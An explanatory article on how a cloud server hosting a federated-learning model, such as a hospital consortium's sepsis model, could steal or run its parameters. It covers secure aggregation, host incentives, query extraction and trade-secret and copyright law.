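# Theft of a Federated Model's Parameters by the Cloud Server That Hosts It

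## How a federated model comes to run on a rented server

Federated learning lets several organisations or devices train one machine-learning model together without pooling their data. Each participant trains on its own records and sends only the result to a central server, the aggregator, which combines the results into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name and the basic method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had mobile phones in mind, where what people type could improve a keyboard's suggestions without leaving the phone. Organisations have since adopted the method too, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) calls this the "cross-silo" setting. It says the setting usually has 2 to 100 participants, which often cannot share data for legal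 reasons and may well be competitors.

The owner of a finished model can make money by renting a cloud server, putting the model on it and charging customers for each prediction. The server cannot compute a prediction without the model's parameters, so whoever runs the server can copy them.

Three imaginary hospitals want a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the patient's record. Hospital A has 100 suitable records, Hospital B has 300 and Hospital C has 600. They form a consortium, train the model without exchanging records, and plan to sell predictions to clinics. The consortium is the model owner, the party entitled to the finished model and its income. Whether the hospitals own the model jointly depends on the law and their agreement. The host is the cloud company whose machines will run the model for the clinics, and the clinics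 are the users.

### Parameters and federated averaging

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) represents a neural network as a function, f(x, Θ) = y. For the hospitals, x is a patient's record, y is the estimated risk and Θ is the parameters, a long list of numbers that training adjusts. One parameter might set how heavily a fast pulse counts towards the risk, although a single parameter in a neural network seldom has such a clear meaning. Even a long list can fit in a small file. One network that McMahan and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits has 1,663,370 parameters, which take up less than seven megabytes at four bytes each.

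The rest of the model is its architecture, the plan of which numbers multiply which, and it is rarely a secret. When participants hold the same kind of record about different people, as the hospitals do, they usually all know the architecture in advance, according to Yang, Huang and colleagues in *Federated Learning with Privacy-preserving and Model IP-right-protection*. The parameters are therefore usually the only part a thief still needs.

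The standard way to produce them is federated averaging. In each round the aggregator sends the current parameters to the participants. Each participant improves them on its own records, by repeatedly nudging every parameter in the direction that reduces the model's errors, and sends the new values back. The aggregator then takes an average in which each participant counts in proportion to its number of records:

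$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here K is the number of participants, n_k is the number of records participant k holds, n is the total over all participants, and w with the superscript k is the value that participant k sends back at the end of round t. Suppose that after one round Hospital A has a certain parameter at 0.2, Hospital B has it at 0.4 and Hospital C at 0.5. The new shared value is

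(100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.4 + 600 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.44.

A plain average would give about 0.37. Hospital C raises the result because it has six times as many records as Hospital A. The aggregator does the same for every other parameter, then sends out the new list to begin the next round.

McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit-reading networks gave a bad model when the networks had started from different random values. When both started from the same values, the average did much better on the full training data than either network alone. Participants therefore have to begin each round from a common model, so in the ordinary design the aggregator sends them the current parameters each round. By the end, the aggregator and the hospitals all hold the final parameters.

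### What secure aggregation hides

A participant's records can leak even if they never leave its own systems. *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) notes that aggregation typically runs on readable parameters. The aggregator therefore sees what each participant sends, which can be enough to reconstruct the underlying data. *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning*, an explanatory post from NIST, the US standards institute, describes an attack that recovered nearly perfect approximations of training images from the updates alone.

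Secure aggregation is the usual remedy. It rests on the observation that the aggregator needs only the total of the updates, never any single one. In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, each pair of participants agrees on a random number, a mask; one of the two adds it to what it sends and the other subtracts it. All arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, as a clock's does at twelve. With a limit of 1,000 and masks of 417 (between A and B), 250 (A and C) and 88 (B and C), the hospitals' parameter travels like this:

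| Hospital | Records × value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | +417, +250 | 687 |
| B | 120 | −417, +88 | 791 |
| C | 300 | −250, −88 | 962 |

The three numbers sent look random. Their sum is 2,440, which wraps around to 440, and dividing by the 1,000 records gives 0.44, as before. Every mask has cancelled. (Real parameters are fractions, so participants first round them to whole numbers in a large range; *DisAgg* (2026) reports a negligible loss of model quality if the range runs to 2³² or more.)

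The full protocol has to handle broken connections. If Hospital C drops out after the three have agreed on masks, A's and B's numbers still contain masks that nothing cancels. Participants therefore give one another backup pieces of their masks, which the server can use to reconstruct and remove a missing member's masks. But if C's message was only late, the server could then strip C's masks and read its update. To prevent this, each participant adds a second, private mask. The others will release pieces of a member's shared masks or of its private mask, but never both. The protocol survives the loss of up to a third of the participants. With 1,024 participants and about a million parameters, each participant sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection.

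All of this protects the individual updates but does little to protect the model, because the total left after the masks cancel, divided by the number of records, is the model. Bonawitz and colleagues wanted to protect people's text messages, and a readable total is tolerable for that purpose; they guarantee that the server learns nothing beyond what the total implies. Avent and colleagues list the server's view of each round's total among the limitations of such protocols. A few schemes also hide the total. *EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) proposes one for commercial federations, and *Accurate and Private Diagnosis of Rare Genetic Syndromes from Facial Images* (2025) uses a leftover mask that only the data holders can remove. An ordinary aggregator, with or without secure aggregation, ends the training with a complete, usable copy of the model.

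### From training to a paid service

Once the hospitals are satisfied with the model, they deploy it. Avent and colleagues describe this step as a standard launch, the same for a federated model as for any other. *From Distributed Machine Learning to Federated Learning* (2021) treats deployment of federated and other models as alike only if the finished model can circulate freely; otherwise, the deployment has to take account of who owns what. The consortium has to consider ownership because it makes its living by selling the model's answers and would have little to sell if others could copy the model freely.

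A clinic sends a patient's record over the internet to the host's machine, which runs it through the model, returns only a risk estimate and records a charge. The hospitals receive the income, less the host's fee, and have to agree on how to split it. Avent and colleagues list this as an open research problem in cross-silo learning.

How much the host can still steal depends on who it is. The cloud company that ran the training may offer to run the service too, which is convenient because the model is already on its machines. This arrangement is also the hardest to protect, because encrypting the parameters before launch does not hide them from a company that already has them. Unless the hospitals concealed the model during training, they can rely only on the law, their contract, and ways of recognising a copy later.

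The hospitals may instead take the finished model to a company that had no part in the training. This host has no earlier copy of the model, so protection applied before the upload can work. The aggregator and each hospital still have copies, however, so if a pirated sepsis model turned up for sale, the host would be one of five suspects. *FuSeFL* (2025) treats the participants' copies as a risk in their own right, since some of the organisations that receive an expensive shared model may not be trustworthy.

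The consortium could instead run the service in Hospital C's own machine room. No outside operator would handle the parameters, which would remove the threat of theft by the host, but the consortium would have to buy and staff the hardware. Clinics might still try to rebuild the model from its answers, which Avent and colleagues say has proved possible in many cases, but that is a different threat and doesn't require access to the server.

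With a rented server the exposure is physical and fairly easy to trace. Avent and colleagues define the adversary at the server as someone with root access, meaning full administrative control, whether by design or after a break-in. A cloud operator has that kind of control by design: on an ordinary rented machine it runs the layer of software underneath the customer's own operating system. Without special protection, the parameters lie readable to it in four places:

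- in storage, where the uploaded file sits on the host's disks and in any backups;
- in main memory, into which the prediction program loads the file when the service starts;
- on the link to the GPU, the processor that does most of the arithmetic in a large model, as the program copies the parameters across;
- in the GPU's own memory, where they normally stay for as long as the service runs, because every prediction uses them.

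Ordinary disk encryption protects only the stored file. The program has to decrypt that file before it can calculate with it, and both the parameters and the key are then in main memory. A small model may run without a GPU, which removes two of the places where the parameters are held but still leaves them exposed in main memory.

### The threat as the 2023 survey stated it

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) formulate this threat in *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning*. They write that the party that commissioned the training usually deploys the model to a cloud server to provide predictions and collect payment. The parameters are the owner's intellectual property and need protection if they are to keep earning money, but a "curious cloud server" may steal them while it hosts the model. In cryptography, a "curious" server does its job correctly but tries to learn all it can from what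 it sees. The survey also identifies a danger to users, because the server can see their inputs (for the clinics, patients' records).

The passage cites no incident in which a host stole a model's parameters. Its argument is that the parameters are valuable and the host can read them. It is hard to dispute that this gives hosts the opportunity to steal them, but it doesn't show how often they do.

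The survey sorts threats by the stage at which they arise (data processing, model training, deployment) and by what they damage (security, robustness, privacy). Theft by the host falls under deployment and security. The survey defines security as keeping unauthorised parties away from data and parameters, and privacy as protecting personal information even from someone who has obtained the parameters. A host that copies the sepsis model has therefore breached security even if it learns nothing about any patient.

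Earlier work had described parts of this threat. In 2019 Avent and colleagues discussed the theft of deployed models, but chiefly those on users' own devices, where the possible thief is the phone's owner. Their adversarial server appears in the training stage, where the concern is the participants' data. Yang and colleagues, writing in February 2023, the same month as the survey, list "model plagiarism" among the risks of deployment and stress the commercial value of federated models, but they don't single out the host in that list. Zhang and colleagues brought together a paid service, a valuable set of parameters, and a server operator who can read them.

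The catalogue of defences covers the field up to early 2023 and is no guide to what works now, but the main tools it describes are still the basic ones. Homomorphic encryption lets the host compute on encrypted parameters without decrypting them. Secret sharing splits each parameter into random-looking pieces held by different servers, so no single server can read it. A trusted execution environment uses the processor's hardware to prevent the machine's operator from accessing the memory in which the model runs.

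## What a curious server can do and what counts as theft

Zhang and colleagues call the server that steals the model "curious", a term that describes only how closely a party follows the rules of a joint computation. A server can follow all of those rules and still steal the model.

### Semi-honest and malicious parties

A protocol specifies what each party sends next, given its own input, its random choices and the messages it has received so far. Those three things make up the party's *view*. A semi-honest party (also called "curious" or "honest-but-curious") sends exactly what the protocol prescribes, but it keeps its whole view and may compute anything from it, during or after the run. A malicious party may do anything, including sending false messages, running different software or stopping halfway.

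A protocol is secure against a semi-honest party if the view gives that party nothing beyond what the protocol owes it. Write x for the party's input and y for the result it should get. There must then be an efficient program S, a simulator, that can fake the view from x and y alone:

$$S(x, y) \approx \text{view}$$

Here ≈ means that no practical test can tell the fake from the real thing. If the party could have made up the whole view by itself, it learned nothing new from the real one. Secure aggregation meets this condition. In the hospitals' example, the aggregator receives 687, 791 and 962, and is supposed to learn the total, 440. Anyone who knows the total can pick two random numbers below 1,000, choose a third so that the sum wraps around to 440, and get three numbers that look just like the real messages.

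To define security against a malicious party, cryptographers compare the real run of a protocol with an imaginary one in which a trusted outsider does all the computing. In the imaginary run, the party can only choose which input to hand over and perhaps quit early. The protocol is secure if the party can achieve nothing in the real run that it couldn't achieve in the imaginary one. This standard is much harder to meet, and many designs for private prediction don't attempt it. For example, *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) assumes an honest-but-curious cloud and leaves a fully malicious one out of scope.

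Suppose the hospitals run their ordinary service with no special protection. Under the protocol, the host receives the parameters Θ and a patient's record, computes the risk and sends it back. Because the host is given Θ, the simulator is given it too and can easily simulate the host's view. The unprotected service therefore passes the test, which covers only what a party learns beyond what the protocol gives it.

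So a host that copies readable parameters breaks its contract but not the protocol. It can keep the uploaded file or save a snapshot of the machine's memory without changing any message it sends, and the clinics still get correct predictions and bills. The consortium could add an instruction to delete everything at the end. A host that ignored it would formally count as malicious, but no one could detect this from its messages. If the owner wants copying to count as a failure of the protocol, it needs a different specification, in which the host never receives Θ in readable form, and a protocol that meets it.

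### The argument, premise by premise

The case for worrying about the host rests on four premises:

1. To sell predictions, the host needs the parameters in usable form.
2. Whoever controls a machine can read what the machine uses.
3. The owner cannot see the host make a copy.
4. The copy is worth something to the host.

If all four hold, theft is possible, hard to notice and potentially profitable. It still isn't likely unless the gain outweighs the risk, and most of the disagreement is about whether it does.

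**The host needs usable parameters** in an ordinary service, but not in one that uses homomorphic encryption or secret sharing. A service that hides the users' data does not necessarily hide the model. Talaria, a system by Huang and colleagues, keeps a user's text inside a protected virtual machine. Before this machine sends an intermediate result E to the cloud's GPU, it adds a random mask M. The GPU multiplies by the parameters W and returns (E + M)W, and the protected machine subtracts MW to get EW. In their tests, the accuracy of attempts to reconstruct the user's text fell from over 97.5% to an average of 1.34%, and the outputs were identical to the original model's. But W sits on an ordinary GPU throughout, where the cloud can read it. This is acceptable in their setting because the cloud owns the model. In the consortium's case, Talaria would protect the clinics' patient data but would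 not stop the cloud from copying the model.

On ordinary rented hardware, whoever controls a machine can almost always read what it uses. Trusted execution environments are designed to prevent this, but how well they succeed depends on more than the chip. NEAR AI sells predictions from models running in such environments. Its *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that runs the models on its servers. The intruder could have watched requests as one server processed them, including requests in "confidential mode". Protected memory keeps outsiders away from a program, but it does little against a flaw in the program itself. The report does not mention parameters, but a program that computes predictions normally has access to them too.

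"Whoever controls the machine" also covers fewer people than "the cloud company". In a large firm, most employees cannot read a customer's server memory, and the few who can work under supervision. The premise holds for those few and for anyone who gains their access.

**The owner cannot see the host make a copy.** Copying leaves the original in place, and a snapshot taken from beneath the customer's operating system leaves no trace in the customer's own logs. Any logs that might show it belong to the host. An auditor can check whether the host has sensible procedures and follows them on the days of the visit, which is useful but doesn't monitor the memory. The owner has a better chance of detecting the theft later, if the copy turns up for sale or in a rival's product and the owner can recognise it, but may never get that chance if the host uses the copy quietly.

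**The copy is worth something to the host.** This varies more from case to case than the other premises. A copy of a model that anyone can download is worthless. A good sepsis model might be worth a great deal to a host with its own health business, but rather little to other hosts. There is clearly money in stolen AI. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes criminals who hijack companies' accounts with AI providers and resell the access, sometimes running up fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day. Those criminals steal access to models that are already running, on hardware the victim pays for, whereas someone who steals a parameter file needs hardware to run it. A host already has that hardware, so it can use a copy more easily than most thieves could.

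Huang and colleagues assume that the cloud will follow the protocol but read whatever it can, and their whole system is designed to prevent that reading. They rule out tampering because the cloud's business depends on customers' trust, which any detected tampering would destroy. This argument depends heavily on tampering being detected. A similar argument is the usual reason given for thinking that a large cloud company would never risk stealing a model, but Huang and colleagues use it only to rule out tampering.

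Still, the reply has force, and a rough calculation shows how much. Suppose a host cares only about money. It gains V from a copy, loses L if the theft comes out, and expects discovery with probability p. Copying pays if

$$V > p \times L$$

Suppose the sepsis model is worth $2 million to a thief (all figures here are invented). A cloud giant that would lose $5 billion of business if caught gains from stealing it only if the chance of discovery is below 1 in 2,500. For a small hosting firm that would lose $10 million, the threshold is 1 in 5. Contracts raise the loss, L, by adding damages, and audits slightly raise the chance of discovery, p. Reputation is therefore a good reason to trust a giant with a modest model, but a poor one for trusting an obscure host with a valuable model. It gives no reason to trust a technician who is about to resign, because the technician doesn't bear the company's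 loss.

### Evidence from hosts and their customers

The best recent evidence on how hosts behave concerns prompts, the text that users send to language models. Moore's *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026) describes an experiment in which the industrial security company Dragos planted "canaries", fake secrets that raise an alarm when somebody uses them, in about two million prompts to AI services. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), each prompt between July and November carried a unique web link and credentials, such as keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud. Nobody could learn a secret without reading its prompt, so any use of it showed Dragos which prompt someone had read.

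Some of the findings concern attackers who had broken into three companies that run models for others. The earliest break-in was in mid-July, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October. These included requests the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the attackers must have been copying traffic where it arrived. An attacker who can copy incoming requests may have no access to the memory that holds the model's parameters.

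Other findings concern what providers did themselves, with no break-in. On a marketplace where sellers compete to run models cheaply, some sellers, apparently private individuals on home internet connections, switched on request logging and read what came through. An AI lab in China, which Dragos does not name, fetched the secret links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or "Zero Data Retention", a setting under which the provider should not store the prompt. In one case, someone who must have been reading a stored copy posted a prompt's link in a workplace chat 24 days later.

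Such cases need not be deliberate snooping. The anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes a notice of 24 November from the Chinese developer MiniMax. MiniMax said that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, stored them in logs and opened some of them automatically, including links from requests marked Zero Data Retention. It switched the mechanism off on the routes it had confirmed, and said it had found no sign that prompts or responses had reached third parties. If this is right, a routine security tool broke the retention promise without anyone intending it. A routine tool could leave a stray copy of a parameter file in much the same way.

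OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests on to many such providers, responded within days. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company dropped three providers and withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints (each one provider's access point for one model), some only as a precaution. OpenRouter is adapting the canary method to run such checks continuously, and it wants assurances and validation before it restores the label. It also lists notices from providers, including Together AI, whose *Security event* (2026) confirms an incident involving some prompts that customers submitted in June and July.

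All of this exposed prompts but no parameters. Customers couldn't see whether providers kept their promises, and three providers couldn't even see thieves on their own systems, so the premise that the owner cannot watch for copying looks sound. But once somebody had proof, the commercial punishment was quick, as believers in reputation would predict. The canaries worked because thieves tried the stolen keys on systems that Dragos could watch, whereas a stolen model can run in private without contacting anyone.

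Another set of breaches came closer to the parameters. Fireworks AI runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports the company's finding that a break-in disclosed in early October had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, specifies unfinished model weights. Later in October, as Greig recounts, attackers broke into another cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines and reached more customer data from there. So outsiders reached customers' parameters on a host's systems, but the host was also a victim. The later breach also shows that a host may rent from another host, possibly without the model owner's knowledge.

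The best-known leak of a client-held model came in late January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a large language model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of an early-access customer. That employee was in much the same position as a host's technician, since both work for a company that legitimately received the parameters to use. But the employer was Mistral's customer, not a cloud provider Mistral had hired, and the leak became known because the leaker published the file.

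No public report up to early December 2026 appears to document a cloud host deliberately copying a client's model for its own use. How reassuring this is depends on how often such thefts become public. If each theft had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, twenty thefts would all stay hidden only about 12% of the time. If the chance were one in a hundred, they would all stay hidden about 82% of the time. The lack of reports is better evidence against widespread resale than against private use. Hosts that resold stolen models widely would probably have been caught by now, through a lawsuit or a former employee, but a host that ran a copy privately might well not have been.

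### Hard cases

A workable definition of theft is using control over the host's machines to obtain, keep or run the parameters in ways the owner has not allowed. Copying alone does not count as theft, because a host has to copy the parameters many times just to run the service.

Under this definition, a rogue employee who takes the sepsis model home is a thief, whether or not the company knew. Whether the company was involved matters a good deal to a court deciding who should pay, but much less to an engineer choosing a protection, since the employee can see exactly the data that the company's machines handle. For technical purposes, "the host" therefore has to mean anyone with the operator's powers.

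An intruder who breaks into the host also has those powers and is a thief by the same reasoning, while the host is at most careless. It may be fair to assume that an established cloud company will run the agreed software, but not that an intruder will. A protection proven secure only against curious hosts may therefore fail against an intruder who replaces the program.

If a backup of the model stays on the host's disks after the contract ends, the definition of theft still covers it. The backup was legitimate when it was made, but the host no longer has permission to keep the parameters. "Theft" is a harsh word for forgetting to delete a backup, but the parameters are exposed either way. If the backup holds only an encrypted file and the consortium has the sole key, destroying the key makes the backup useless. Destroying the key does not help with a snapshot of working memory.

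A host might also run the model for itself without exporting it. For example, its health subsidiary could send patients' records to the copy already loaded on the server, without recording the predictions for billing. The host would get for free what the consortium sells, and a system that watches for large outgoing transfers wouldn't detect it because the parameters never leave the server. The definition of theft therefore has to include running the parameters as well as copying them. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that covers this case, though for small devices such as sensors and not for cloud servers. The device runs the model only for users the model's provider has authorised, and only as often as the provider allows. Someone who controls the rest of the device can't get extra predictions.

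The last case is a host that fine-tunes its copy by training it further on its own data. Every parameter may shift a little, say from 0.44 to 0.46, so that none matches the original. Most of the new model's ability still comes from the consortium's training, so whether the host started from the consortium's parameters is a better test of theft than how similar the two sets of parameters look. This test is harder to apply if the host uses its readable copy to answer a million invented cases and trains a fresh network on the answers, because the new network contains none of the consortium's parameters. The host has still stolen those parameters, since it ran the model a million times without permission, but a customer who had paid for the same million answers could have built the same network.

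### Learning a model from its answers

A clinic might try to rebuild a model from its answers, which is called query extraction. *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines this as using query access to recover a model's parameters or build an approximation of the model. Kiri and colleagues set separate goals for preventing direct leakage, where the attacker reads the model, and indirect leakage through its outputs.

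For very simple models, query extraction can be exact. Suppose the hospitals had used logistic regression, which multiplies each of d inputs by a weight, adds a constant b and squeezes the sum into a probability p:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b)}}$$

Rearranging gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

The user knows the left side from the answer and the x values from the question. That leaves d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and b, and each answer supplies one linear equation in them. With d + 1 suitable questions there is exactly one solution. Take a model with two inputs, pulse and temperature, each on a scale where 0 is normal:

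| Pulse | Temperature | Answer p | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1192 | −2.0 | b = −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2689 | −1.0 | pulse weight = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3775 | −0.5 | temperature weight = 1.5 |

Three answers are enough to work out the whole model, provided each question adds information the others don't. Three questions that varied only the pulse would leave the temperature weight unknown. Anyone who has recovered the model can make predictions without paying for them. For a patient with both values at 1, the sum is −2 + 1 + 1.5 = 0.5, which means a risk of 62%. Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that this kind of equation-solving worked against commercial prediction services.

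The same counting applies to Talaria. During set-up, the user's protected machine receives the products of W with m known rows of numbers. Huang and colleagues choose m smaller than d, the number of rows in W, so infinitely many versions of W fit those products. But in operation the machine also receives the exact product EW for every piece of text, and once it has d independent rows of these, W can be calculated. W is then protected because Huang and colleagues also lock down the machine's software so that the user cannot use it to solve for the parameters.

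Large neural networks do not give way so easily. Their layers make the equations non-linear, and there can be billions of unknowns. Many different lists of parameters also produce identical answers, since swapping two units in a layer along with their connections changes nothing. Partial recovery is possible. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. But a thief who wants to sell predictions doesn't need the original numbers. It is usually enough to collect N questions x with the model's answers M(x) and train a substitute f′ to agree with them, choosing the substitute's parameters to make the total disagreement ℓ as small as possible:

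$$\min_{f'} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f'(x_i), M(x_i)\big)$$

The substitute may match the original on ordinary patients and go wrong on rare ones that the questions never covered.

Recent work has not solved the problem of query extraction. Zhao and colleagues describe the standard defences for cloud services as monitoring queries, limiting them and making the answers less precise. They say it is still a challenge to make these defences work without spoiling the service for honest users. Kiri and colleagues wrote in 2026 that many designs that place part of a model in protected hardware do not account for query extraction at all. They propose capping the number of predictions, but leave the model's provider to set the limit.

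A host that cannot read the parameters can therefore still open an account, perhaps under another name, and buy predictions as a clinic would. If patients' records and the resulting risks pass through its machines in readable form, the host can instead collect its N examples by logging the clinics' own traffic, as the marketplace sellers logged prompts. Hiding the parameters does little to prevent this unless the inputs and outputs are also hidden, and even then the host might find a user willing to share them.

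Query limits help most when extraction takes many queries. If the consortium sold a logistic model with 40 inputs, 41 answers would reveal it, and no clinic would accept a limit below 41. If imitating the consortium's neural network took a million answers and each clinic could submit 200 records a day, one account would need almost 14 years, but fifty accounts would need only 100 days. The consortium would therefore also have to check that its customers are real clinics with real patients. None of these measures would stop a host that logs everyone's traffic, because it can collect the answers without exceeding any limit.

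The consortium could also give coarser answers. In the example above, rounding to whole percentages changes the three answers to 12%, 27% and 38%, but the thief still recovers practically the same weights, 1.00 and 1.50. Rounding to the nearest ten per cent raises the thief's estimate for the fourth patient to 72%, when the truth is 62%, although further questions would narrow the error. If the service returned only "high risk" or "low risk", each answer would carry at most one bit of information. Determining 40 numbers to 20 binary digits each would then take at least 800 answers, whereas 41 exact probabilities were enough before.

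Zhao and colleagues treat the defence as an optimisation problem in which a thief's substitute should be as wrong as possible while the change to honest users' answers stays below a tolerance ε. The hospitals would have to set ε by what doctors need. Doctors deciding whether to start antibiotics might manage with "high" and "low", but those ranking thirty patients for a single intensive-care bed could not. Coarser answers force an imitator to make more queries. But the answers must still be informative enough for clinics to pay for them, and an imitator can learn from the same information.

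## What rights the owner has in the parameters

Zhang and colleagues call the parameters the owner's intellectual property. In law, that term covers several separate rights, each with its own conditions, and the US, the EU and the UK have not created one specifically for AI models. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a lawyers' guide, therefore matches each part of a model to the rights that fit it. Copyright can cover the code and a patent can cover a method, but for the parameters the owner has to rely mainly on trade secret law and contract.

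### Trade secrets

In the US, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. In the EU, Directive 2016/943 obliges member states to offer a similar claim in their own courts. The conditions are nearly the same:

- the information is secret, meaning that people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot easily find it out;
- it has commercial value because it is secret;
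- the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

Trade secret law suits learned parameters better than copyright or patent law does, because the owner need not register anything and it makes no difference whether a person or a computer produced the information.

The sepsis model meets the first two conditions if the hospitals and the aggregator have kept their copies secret, since clinics pay for predictions they cannot make on their own. A very simple model might not qualify, because the DTSA does not protect what others can readily ascertain by proper means, and reverse engineering is a proper means. A logistic model with 40 inputs comes close to being readily ascertainable, since anyone can work out its parameters from 41 exact answers. The hospitals' best reply would be that their terms of service forbid clinics to reconstruct the model. The owner of a large neural network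 has little reason to worry about losing protection this way.

The host received the parameters lawfully, so a claim against it has to concern what it did next. Under the DTSA, someone who acquired a secret under a duty to keep it secret or limit its use misappropriates it by using or disclosing it without consent. That covers a host that runs the model for its own health business. The directive has a similar rule, and it also makes unauthorised copying of electronic files under the holder's control unlawful in itself, so the hospitals might have a claim over a hidden backup even if the host never ran the model. In the US the hospitals could also try to argue that copying alone is unlawful, because improper means include breaching a duty of secrecy, but the host would answer that it already had the parameters with their permission.

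A successful claimant can get an injunction (a court order to stop) and damages. A US court can add up to twice those damages if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious. The claim also covers a buyer who knew, or should have known, that the model was stolen, even though the buyer has no contract with the hospitals. It does not cover a competitor who independently trained an equally good model.

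The owner's rights are harder to establish over a fine-tuned copy. The directive lets the holder act against goods that "significantly" benefit from an unlawfully used secret, and a fine-tuned copy of the sepsis model would seem to fit, even if fine-tuning had changed every parameter. It is less clear whether a model that customers reach only over the internet counts as "goods".

### Whether handing over the parameters ends the secrecy

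WIPO's *Developing and protecting AI systems*, guidance from the UN's intellectual property agency, suggests that trade secret protection could work particularly well for AI if outsiders can see only the system's output. The clinics see only output, but the host can read the parameters themselves. A host accused of theft could therefore argue that the owner did not take reasonable measures to keep the parameters secret, because it gave a readable file to another company.

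The usual argument that parameters remain secret when a cloud server hosts them is that the law requires only reasonable measures to protect a secret. Companies routinely share secrets with employees, suppliers and auditors. The UK chapter of Chambers notes that confidential disclosure to a regulator or auditor does not end secrecy, and the same reasoning should apply to a host that has promised confidentiality. Otherwise, many businesses would lose protection for the secrets they store in the cloud.

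This seems right, but it depends on there being a promise, and what is reasonable changes with the protections available. The same UK chapter already lists encryption of weights among the measures a court would expect. As it gets cheaper to run a model in memory the host cannot read, judges may start to ask why the owner of a valuable model did not do so. Hospitals that use an established cloud under written confidentiality terms probably have little to fear from the objection today, but they would have much more to fear if they had uploaded the unencrypted file to the cheapest seller on a marketplace without reading the terms.

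The hospitals' own copies may be a bigger danger to their claim. If a researcher at Hospital A posts the file online with a scientific article, Hospitals B and C lose the secret too.

### Proving what happened inside another company

AI companies often sue over trade secrets, partly because they have few other rights, according to lawyers cited in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. A suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how such a claim can fail before anyone examines the evidence.

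xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of obtaining secrets through engineers it had hired away. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. xAI then asked for a six-month pause to investigate and strengthen its claims, and the judge refused. It should have investigated before suing, she said, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). On 15 June she dismissed the amended version for good. As Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports, xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to divulge confidential information, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have disclosed any. Asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, the judge reasoned, in the account of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI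 Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

Unlike xAI, the hospitals would not have to explain how the host got the parameters or show that it knew they were confidential, because they uploaded the file themselves under a contract the host accepted. But they would know nothing about what the host did with the parameters. The relevant facts are in the host's logs, and a US court normally lets a claimant demand the other side's records only after the complaint survives a motion to dismiss. To survive, the complaint must already contain facts that make the accusation plausible.

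The hospitals would need outside evidence of the theft: testimony from a former employee, a leaked file, or a rival product in which they can detect their watermark. A contractual right to audit the host might also help if they used it before the logs expired.

### Copyright and the missing author

Copyright would suit the hospitals well if they had it. The host may make the copies it needs to run the service, but any further copy would infringe. In the US, a claimant does not have to prove intent or knowledge.

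The parameters may not qualify for copyright, which generally requires a human author. Training and averaging produced the value 0.44 automatically, and nobody at the hospitals chose it. The hospitals' engineers did choose the records, the architecture and the length of training, but they made those choices to get accurate predictions and had no idea what any parameter would be. A photographer also lets a machine make the picture, but chooses the lens and the light with a fair idea of what the picture will look like.

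Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models weights protected databases* (2024) adds an argument from EU law, under which expression dictated by technical function is not original. It argues that each weight is a simple instruction that can be expressed only as a number. This is slightly too strong, because a model can give identical answers with many different lists of numbers. But nobody chooses among those lists for expressive reasons, so the weights are probably still not original.

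Chambers considers copyright in weights unlikely in the US, where no court had squarely recognised it by mid-2026, and doubtful in the EU and the UK. Unusually, section 9(3) of the UK's copyright statute protects some computer-generated works that have no human author, and the hospitals could argue that it covers parameters. No court has tested this argument, and the UK government has proposed removing the provision.

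The program that loads the parameters and computes the predictions has copyright because people wrote it, even if the parameters do not. A host that takes the program along with the model infringes that copyright, but a careful thief would avoid this by writing a new program.

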